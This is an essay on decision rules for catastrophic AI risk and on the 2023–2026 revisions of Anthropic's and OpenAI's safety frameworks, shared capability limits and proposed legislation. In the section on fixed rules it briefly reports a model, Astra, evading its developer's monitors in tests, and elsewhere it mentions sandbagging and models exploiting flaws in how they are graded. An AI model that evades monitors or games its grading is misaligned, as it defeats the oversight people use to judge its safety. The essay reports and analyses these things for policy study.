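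Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking gambles with tiny chances of enormous payoffs must have one of three unwelcome features. Under a reckless theory, any certain good is worse than a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one. Under a timid theory, there are cases where no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. Under the remaining theories, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

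An expected-value rule is reckless unless there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be. The same reasoning applies to disasters, as Russell (2021) explains in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. Suppose that a quadrillion people could live in the future, and that a new model would save 100,000 lives but raise the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The added risk is an expected loss of a million lives, so the rule forbids the release. But if the model also had a one in 500 million chance of preventing extinction, perhaps by helping safety researchers, the rule would require the release. The 100,000 lives hardly affect the decision, which depends on which of two unmeasurable probabilities is larger.

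In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero. People who take this approach disagree about the threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel later proposed 1 in a million. The lower end of Anthropic's range for a catastrophe from new biological weapons, 1 in 20,000 per decade, is below Buffon's threshold but above Borel's.

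Barrington points out that anyone who rounds small risks down to zero is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one with the same negligible probability. A developer following Buffon would have no reason to cut a 1-in-20,000 risk to 1 in 20 million, even for free. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, adds that a procedure for handling gambles whose outcomes are all improbable, like the choice among 10 million pills, can bring back the reckless verdicts.

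A ceiling on value avoids recklessness more simply, but it makes present choices depend on remote events. If people in distant galaxies already live so well that the universe is close to the ceiling, curing a disease on Earth adds almost nothing. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) makes a similar argument about lives in ancient Egypt and concludes that it is more reasonable to accept the reckless verdicts, including the verdict that a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many happy lives is better than the certainty of saving one person from malaria.

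This dispute gives little support to a limit on catastrophic risk. A cut-off for negligible probabilities is a threshold, but it permits small risks without forbidding large ones. The dispute matters less for AI as a whole than people sometimes suggest, because even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction is far too large to ignore. It matters more when a developer claims that one release has a tiny chance of transforming the future. That claim should carry little weight unless the developer has looked equally hard for tiny chances of disaster.

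### Fat tails

A probability distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a fat tail can make expected loss infinite. He assumed that people have too little data to know how bad warming could get, and that the loss of wellbeing grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. His "dismal theorem" then implies that society should give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little consumption in the worst future, so cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

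Suppose an AI incident kills at least one person, and the chance that it kills at least *N* people is 1/*N*^α. If α is 1.4, the figure for terrorist attacks, the average death toll is about 3.5. But if α is 0.5, the average depends almost entirely on the largest disaster that the analyst thinks possible.

| Largest possible disaster | Average deaths if α = 1.4 | Average deaths if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
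| 1 million deaths | 3.5 | About 2,000 |
| 8 billion deaths | 3.5 | About 179,000 |
| No maximum | 3.5 | Infinite |

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the loss of wellbeing has no maximum. Such a loss function also implies that society should spend nearly everything it has to avoid even a minuscule chance of losing all consumption, and nobody behaves that way. People can also learn from early signs of danger and change course before the worst happens.

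Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. Extinction kills a finite number of existing people, and Jones treats it as a finite loss by setting the value of being dead at zero. Weitzman accepted that a maximum loss would make the answer finite, but worried that the answer would then depend heavily on the maximum. It does in the last column of the table, where raising the maximum from a million deaths to everyone's death increases the answer ninetyfold. Learning from early signs is also less reliable for AI than for a slowly warming climate, because a model could cause great harm soon after its release.

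Fat tails give some support to a risk threshold. To limit the chance of a disaster that kills at least a million people, a regulator needs to estimate only the probability of such a disaster. To calculate expected value, the regulator must also estimate how that probability is spread across all the larger death tolls. But a single limit, like a severity cut-off, treats a million deaths and eight billion alike.

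### Estimates that look best

An expected-value rule picks the option with the highest estimate, and the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In one of their examples, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so the chosen option will usually be worth less than the analyst estimated, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

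Suppose an AI developer compares ten plans for releasing a model. Each plan would do 50 units of net harm, but the developer's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 100. The highest of the ten estimates will, on average, show a net benefit of about 104 units, and there is a 97.5% chance that at least one plan will appear to do more good than harm.

The same thing happens when several companies each estimate the value of building a dangerous model, because the most optimistic company determines whether it gets built. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If the true value is −50 and five companies make independent errors of the same size as before, there is an 84% chance that at least one will judge the project worthwhile.

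Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average value of similar past options. If past plans had an average value of −50 and a standard deviation of 50, the developer should revise an estimate of +104 to about −19 and reject the plan. AI developers have few comparable cases, so they would have to choose the average and standard deviation by judgment. A company could reduce the problem further by asking people who did not propose a plan to estimate its value.

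The optimizer's curse also affects numerical limits. Suppose a model's true risk is twice the limit, but estimation error gives it a 16% chance of appearing to pass. A developer that tries ten versions, each with the same true risk and an independent estimate, has a better than 80% chance of finding at least one that appears to pass. Smith and Winkler's argument therefore supports more cautious estimates under either kind of rule, but gives no reason to prefer a threshold.

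### When the analysis is wrong

A risk estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discuss safety studies that report extremely low probabilities, such as those for particle colliders. They point out that the true risk has two parts:

chance the analysis is sound × risk if it is sound + chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed.

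Suppose a developer's safety case puts the risk of catastrophe from a model at 0.001%. Reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the case contains a serious mistake, and that the risk would then be 1%. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.001% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.051%.

That is about fifty times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The model's reported risk is a tenth of the 0.01% limit, but its overall risk is five times the limit. More detailed work within the same safety case would hardly help, because even if it cut the reported risk to 0.0001%, the overall risk would still be about 0.05%.

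A second, independent argument would help much more. If each argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and either one, if sound, is enough to show that the risk is 0.001%, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%. The overall risk falls to about 0.0035%, which is within the limit. This calculation requires the arguments to be independent, and two teams that rely on the same tests could easily make the same mistake.

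Serious analysts make such mistakes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. It did, and the bomb released 15 megatons of energy, about two and a half times what they predicted.

Model error weakens any rule that relies on a very low estimate of risk. It can also undermine a capability threshold, because the tests may have missed a dangerous ability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's point about model error supports weighing risks more cautiously, with independent reviews and several layers of protection. It also gives regulators a reason to disbelieve anyone who reports a one-in-a-billion risk without a comparably reliable argument.

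### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Some philosophers keep the weighing but change how it treats risk. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may care about the worst outcomes of a gamble more than their probabilities alone would justify. For a gamble with two outcomes, her rule gives

value = worse outcome + *r*(*q*) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where *q* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*q*) = *q*, this is the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*q*) = *q*², the person is cautious, because a 50% chance of the better outcome counts as only 25%.

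Consider again a release with a benefit of 100 and a 0.05% chance of a catastrophe that costs 100,000. Its expected value is +50. With *r*(*q*) = *q*², Buchak's rule gives

−99,900 + 0.9995² × 100,000 ≈ 0,

so the release only just breaks even. For rare catastrophes, squaring the probability has nearly the same effect as doubling the loss, and raising it to the tenth power has nearly the same effect as multiplying the loss by ten. The break-even probability falls from 0.1% to 0.05% or 0.01%, but it still rises with the benefit. Buchak's rule therefore supports more cautious weighing and doesn't produce a fixed limit.

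A rule that gives more weight to bad outcomes can still let vast stakes dominate a decision. Beckstead and Thomas show that such a rule is reckless unless utility has a ceiling, because a large enough prize can make up for however little weight its probability gets. Risk aversion also doesn't always favour caution about AI. If the worst outcome is a pandemic that an AI system could have stopped, a risk-averse person may want the system sooner.

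Zhao defends maximising expected value in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, arguing that good and bad luck tend to balance out over a long series of decisions, so all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to follow the rule every time. This argument is strong for decisions about hospital budgets or road safety, but weaker for those that risk human extinction, because extinction ends the series and leaves no later gains to balance the loss.

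### Using a range of probabilities

Buchak's rule still needs a single probability for each outcome, which AI developers rarely have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with an urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite. A simpler explanation is that they prefer to bet when they know the odds.

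Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989, allows for this preference. The decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected value across all the probabilities that fit the evidence, then chooses the option for which that value is highest. Unlike simple maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcome, however improbable, this rule still uses probabilities.

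Suppose the evidence about a release is consistent with any probability of catastrophe from 0.001% to 0.4%, a 400-fold range like Anthropic's for biological weapons. With a benefit of 100 and a possible loss of 100,000, the expected value ranges from +99 to −300. If holding the model back is worth zero, the developer should hold it back.

Judging a release by its lowest expected value can seem too pessimistic. A compromise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to several decision theorists, takes a weighted average of the lowest expected value and the expected value under the developer's best estimate. The more the developer trusts that estimate, the more weight it gets. Suppose the best estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 0.05%, which gives the release an expected value of +50, and the lowest expected value is −300. The developer should then go ahead only if it gives its best estimate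 a weight above about 86%.

For a simple choice between releasing a model and waiting at no risk, maxmin expected utility gives the same result as an expected-value rule that uses the highest plausible probability of catastrophe. Maxmin resembles a precautionary trigger because poor evidence counts against release, but greater benefits can still justify a greater risk. It can also favour release when waiting is dangerous. If a careless competitor might release a model instead, and the lowest expected value is −500 for waiting and −300 for releasing, maxmin favours releasing.

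The main difficulty is deciding which probabilities fit the evidence, since one extreme forecaster could determine the result. Some versions exclude probabilities whose evidence falls below a chosen standard, which brings back a threshold, but for the quality of evidence rather than the size of the risk. Maxmin expected utility and Buchak's rule also violate the independence axiom, so a developer that follows either sometimes has a reason to refuse free information, as it can under a strict risk limit.

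### Consent and the sharing of gains

All these rules could approve a gamble in which one group takes the benefits and another bears the danger. Suppose a release has a total benefit of 100 and an expected loss of 50. The developer and its billion customers get 95 of the benefit, while the danger falls equally on all eight billion people.

| | Benefit | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and customers | 95 | 6.25 | +88.75 |
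| Seven billion other people | 5 | 43.75 | −38.75 |
| Everyone | 100 | 50 | +50 |

The release passes an expected-value test even though it leaves most people worse off and they never agreed to it. Those who gain could compensate everyone else and still be better off, but the rule doesn't require them to. They would also have to pay before the release, because they couldn't compensate anyone it killed.

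In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain a disproportionate share of the profits and glory, but he leaves this out of his analysis.

Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable. Drivers impose risks on pedestrians without asking each of them, and a single objector could block any new technology. Waiting also harms people without their consent. By Bostrom's reasoning, people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch, so no launch date would suit everyone.

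In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more practical standard. People have a right not to be exposed to danger, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person. Pedestrians, for example, accept some danger from cars but also benefit from ambulances and deliveries. Under this standard, an AI developer would have to show that each person it endangers can expect to benefit, which it can't do by adding up total benefits and harms.

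This objection supports limiting the risk to any one person, as well as weighing benefits. The American nuclear safety goals and the British risk regions both contain such limits. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is half the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The experts' estimate, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 1 in 2,600 a year, nearly four times the limit. A limit set by the developer would only partly answer the objection, because the people exposed to the risk would have no more say in the limit than in the decision to release.

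## Rules fixed in advance and judgment at the time

Someone who accepts expected-value reasoning may still want a threshold, because the best rule to adopt in advance can differ from the choice that looks best later. A developer that decides case by case does so after it has paid for a model and while customers are waiting for it. A rule fixed in advance can protect the developer from its own later judgment, but only if it doesn't rewrite the rule when the model arrives. Anthropic replaced its main commitments in February 2026, and OpenAI announced six months later that it would revise its framework.

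### Why an expected-value reasoner might adopt a threshold

People who have spent a year building a model tend to find reasons to think it is safe, even when they mean to be honest. Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 100 but has a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe with a harm of 100,000. Its expected value is 100 − 300 = −200. If hopeful staff estimate the chance at 0.075%, a quarter of its true size, the expected value appears to be +25 and the release goes ahead. A year earlier, with no model to defend, the same staff might have agreed that a model with such abilities needed stronger safeguards before release.

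A fixed rule also leads to mistakes, so the developer has to compare the expected losses from following the rule with those from deciding at the time. Suppose that over ten close decisions, the rule would wrongly block two safe releases worth 50 each, a loss of 100. If the developer decided each case at the time, it would allow both, but it might also allow one dangerous release with an expected loss of 200. The rule is better only if the chance of that mistake is above 50%, so a developer that trusts its future judgment has less reason to adopt one.

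Even an unbiased developer can have a problem that economists call time inconsistency, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce today but won't be the best to carry out later, even if the planner's information and goals stay the same. One of their examples is a government that announces it won't pay for dams on a flood plain, to keep people from building there. Once there are houses on the plain, protecting them is worth the money, and people build because they expect the government to protect them.

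Safeguards for AI can work the same way. Suppose a developer has these options:

| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Build safeguards early, then release on time | 90 |
| Release on time without safeguards | 50 |
| Delay the release until safeguards are ready | 20 |

If the safeguards aren't ready when the model is, a developer that maximises expected value will release anyway, because releasing is worth 50 and delaying is worth 20. Product managers who are judged on sales can predict this, so they have little reason to spend money on safeguards early, and the developer ends up with 50. If they believe the developer would delay, they build the safeguards in time, and the developer gets 90 without having to delay.

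The threat works only if people believe it, and they have little reason to believe a company that can quickly cancel the rule. Kydland and Prescott wanted institutions that make rules slow to change, such as a law that delays new economic policy rules by two years. An AI developer could promise to wait before weakening its framework. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, but doesn't require the developer to wait before making the change.

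Outsiders can also check a threshold more easily than an expected-value calculation. The calculation depends on the company's estimates of benefit, harm and probability, and a small change to any of them can reverse a close decision. An outsider who has a published threshold and a test score only has to compare two numbers. Most developers give up part of this advantage by letting a committee decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

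A visible threshold matters even more when rival developers want to agree to hold back. They could hardly agree to stop "when expected harm exceeds expected benefit", because each would estimate these differently and none could tell honest disagreement from cheating. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate on whatever option stands out, even if it isn't the best one. A crude limit that every developer can see may therefore work better than a more accurate rule that each would apply differently.

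### When the fixed rule is wrong

A rule fixed in advance can go wrong when circumstances change. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. As other tools improve, a model may cross OpenAI's threshold while adding little to what people can already do. A fixed rule can also omit a danger that the developer did not yet know how to measure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards as subjects for research. Neither had a threshold the following year, when Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors in tests.

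The philosopher J. J. C. Smart's *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956) calls it "rule-worship" to obey a rule when breaking it would plainly do more good. The usual reply is that people who make an exception whenever they think they have a good reason will sometimes be wrong. This reply is persuasive when a developer has a strong financial interest in the exception, but it doesn't show that a rule should have no exceptions.

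METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies included an escape clause. A developer could continue its work if careless rivals were advancing quickly, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that the work was no longer safe. An exception would be possible but embarrassing, which seems a reasonable compromise as long as the company uses the clause instead of changing the policy.

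### Anthropic's if-then commitments, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic built its first policy, published in September 2023, on what it calls "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model had certain dangerous abilities, the company would need stricter safeguards before training or launching it. When Anthropic replaced these commitments on 24 February 2026, it compared its original hopes with the results.

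| What Anthropic hoped for in 2023 | What it reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy would push its own staff to build safeguards | It did, and ASL-3 proved feasible at reasonable cost |
| Other developers would adopt similar policies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, and governments later began to require published frameworks |
| Crossing a threshold would help people agree about the danger | This mostly failed, because tests could not settle whether models had crossed |
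| Governments would help with safeguards that one company could not build | Federal action was slow, and politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth |

The two failures made each other worse. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. This unclear evidence led Anthropic to add its own safeguards, but it was not enough to persuade governments to act.

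The later safeguards looked unachievable without government help. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic chose to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

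The ASL-3 safeguards are the best evidence that the thresholds had some effect. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies and later worked on Anthropic's, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the 2023 policy. Many departments had to cooperate, and some had other priorities and customers who complained about blocked requests. Staff who wanted to loosen a safeguard also knew they would have to explain the change in the next public report.

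Yet Anthropic adjusted that rule too. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by some insiders with access to the systems that handle model weights. The threshold led to real security work, but Anthropic still decided how much security was enough.

### Karnofsky's defence and the critics' reply

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic should never have given the impression that it would pause alone. He says the policies were meant to speed up work on safeguards, give lawmakers something to copy and build agreement about the risks, and that a large voluntary pause was never a main goal. He would rather get the most safety for a given commercial cost than impose requirements that cost a great deal and achieve little.

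The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers for models that Anthropic's leaders thought they might well have within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He expected a pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He accepts that pausing unilaterally might be right in some future situation, but he doubts that anyone can describe that situation well enough to commit to it now.

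He also argues that harsh consequences distort risk assessment. If concluding that a model has crossed a threshold would force a pause that nobody in the company wants, staff will feel pressure to conclude that it hasn't. Staff can be more honest in a report that only has to describe the risk. This is a strong objection to thresholds that a company enforces on itself, and it fits the result in decision theory that a strict limit can give a developer a reason not to test. The objection is weaker when someone outside the company judges the tests.

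Critics replied that Anthropic had dropped a promise just as keeping it was about to require sacrifices. One recalled employees saying, more than a dozen times, that the policy tied the company to the mast like Ulysses, so that it could not give in to temptation later. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Some had warned from the start that a company cannot commit itself with a document it can rewrite at any time.

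Karnofsky answers that he always expected large revisions, that the original idea included escape clauses, and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral judge. Some critics thought the financial interests of the company's leaders deserved more attention in the debate.

The timing supports the critics. Less than nine months after the change, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, so the old requirements would probably have started to constrain it by then. Karnofsky says openly that he wanted to change the policy before the requirements took effect, because he thought they were already distorting the company's plans.

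It is harder to say whether Anthropic gave in to temptation or learned something new. It learned that tests were less conclusive, and governments slower to act, than it had hoped. But it had already recognised in 2023 that it probably couldn't build the later safeguards alone. If its promise depended on help from governments or on similar action by competitors, it could have said so prominently in the policy, so that outsiders would know how far to rely on the promise.

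Anthropic's new policy also contains fewer promises that a regulator could hold it to. Under California and New York law, Anthropic could have been fined for breaking an if-then commitment in a published framework. It complies with these laws through separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework.

Anthropic now relies partly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that are "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. The company will grade its own progress. Karnofsky expects ambitious but achievable goals to motivate staff better than standards they regard as impossible, though he calls this an open question.

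He may be right about motivation, but staff choose the roadmap's goals partly by asking what they can achieve, whereas the old thresholds were meant to depend on how dangerous a model was. If danger grows faster than Anthropic's ability to deal with it, the company could meet every goal and still be unsafe.

### OpenAI's revision of its framework

OpenAI had already loosened its rules once. As Fortune (2025) reported, the company used to say that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but in April 2025 it began to allow the release of high-risk models with appropriate safeguards. The older rule already rated models after their safeguards were in place, so the change was smaller than it sounds. But safeguards no longer had to bring a model's rating down to "medium" or lower, and a committee would instead judge whether they were sufficient. OpenAI also moved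 political persuasion out of the framework and into its ordinary usage rules.

The next revision began while Astra was approaching the Critical level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI wrote that the work on tighter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The threshold led OpenAI to accept this cost and delay, so it was more than a public relations exercise.

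It is difficult to say how much of the delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI suspended some research immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face and would probably have done so without any framework. But it added the extra requirements for Astra only when it couldn't rule out the Critical level, so the threshold seems to have caused at least that part of the delay.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, which the press called a rewrite. Axios explained in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching the critical levels it described. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. The company disputes this and says the team remains.

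OpenAI has since published several documents about how it manages risk, but by early December it had not released a new framework and was still using the old ratings. In its September guidelines on safety cases, OpenAI wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it promised that concrete policy proposals for pacing AI development would come "soon".

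The changes OpenAI has described so far would add to its duties, since it wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and not just before release. Anthropic's revision, by contrast, removed a promise to pause. But outsiders can't know until they see the new text whether OpenAI will keep the old framework's halt at the Critical level.

OpenAI has a good reason to change its framework. Astra and both GPT-6.2 models are already at Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level, so the framework would require nothing more of a model far more capable than Astra at cybersecurity. A company in this position needs new thresholds, but it will be choosing them when it already knows roughly what its next models can do, which removes much of the advantage of setting them in advance.

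### A shared limit based on perplexity

One company's promise is weak partly because its rivals haven't made the same one. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time.

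According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. Common rules would let each developer know what its rivals had to do. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

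One of the measures OpenAI suggests is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. At 50%, the perplexity is 2, so a lower score means a better model. (In practice, models predict pieces of words, and developers would have to adjust for the different ways their models divide up text.)

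Perplexity has some of the qualities that a threshold shared by developers needs. Developers could measure it cheaply on the same passages, without having to agree about terrorists' intentions or hire weapons experts. It also tends to keep improving after models have reached the top of exam-style benchmarks. But it is less directly related to catastrophe than a capability threshold is, because nobody can tell from a model's perplexity whether it could attack a power grid.

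Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He knows the measure well, having co-written a 2020 paper on how predictably language models get better at predicting text as they grow. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

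His last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Suppose two models both have a perplexity of 4, but one has had ten times as much reinforcement learning and can break into well-defended networks. A perplexity limit would treat them alike. Developers at the limit would put more computing power into reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover and which can also teach models to exploit flaws in how they are graded. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other tests, which would help, but those tests would bring back the ambiguity that Anthropic complained about.

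In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, Downes (2026) called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too dismissive if someone independent decides when a limit may rise. If the developers decide among themselves, he has a point, because they could all agree to raise the limit whenever it began to hold them back. A shared limit protects each company against its rivals, but it doesn't protect the public if all the companies make the same mistake or face the same temptation.

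### Amodei's proposed legislation

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a law, which companies could not rewrite on their own. It would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company, and it would let the government block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would also make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

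The proposal combines a fixed rule with judgment. The waiting period would apply however beneficial the next model might be. Officials who had not built the model and would not profit from it would decide in each case whether to block training. Williams and Freund had urged Anthropic to push harder for regulation, and the proposal is a considerable step in that direction. It also addresses part of Karnofsky's complaint about distorted assessments, since the company's staff would no longer be the only people judging the evidence.

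A fixed wait would slow AI development most when it was moving fastest. If a new generation of models takes six months to build, a three-month wait extends the cycle to nine months and slows progress by a third. If AI systems cut the building time to one month, the same wait extends the cycle to four months and slows progress by three-quarters. This is useful if the main danger is that AI research speeds up faster than people can check it. But three months could be far too short to understand an unusually dangerous model, and needlessly long for one that turned out to be safe.

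Such a law would bind only developers under the government's jurisdiction, so a country that feared foreign competitors might hesitate to pass it. Officials would also need a way to decide which models count as much stronger than their predecessors, and a developer with a nearly finished model would have a strong incentive to argue that its model doesn't.
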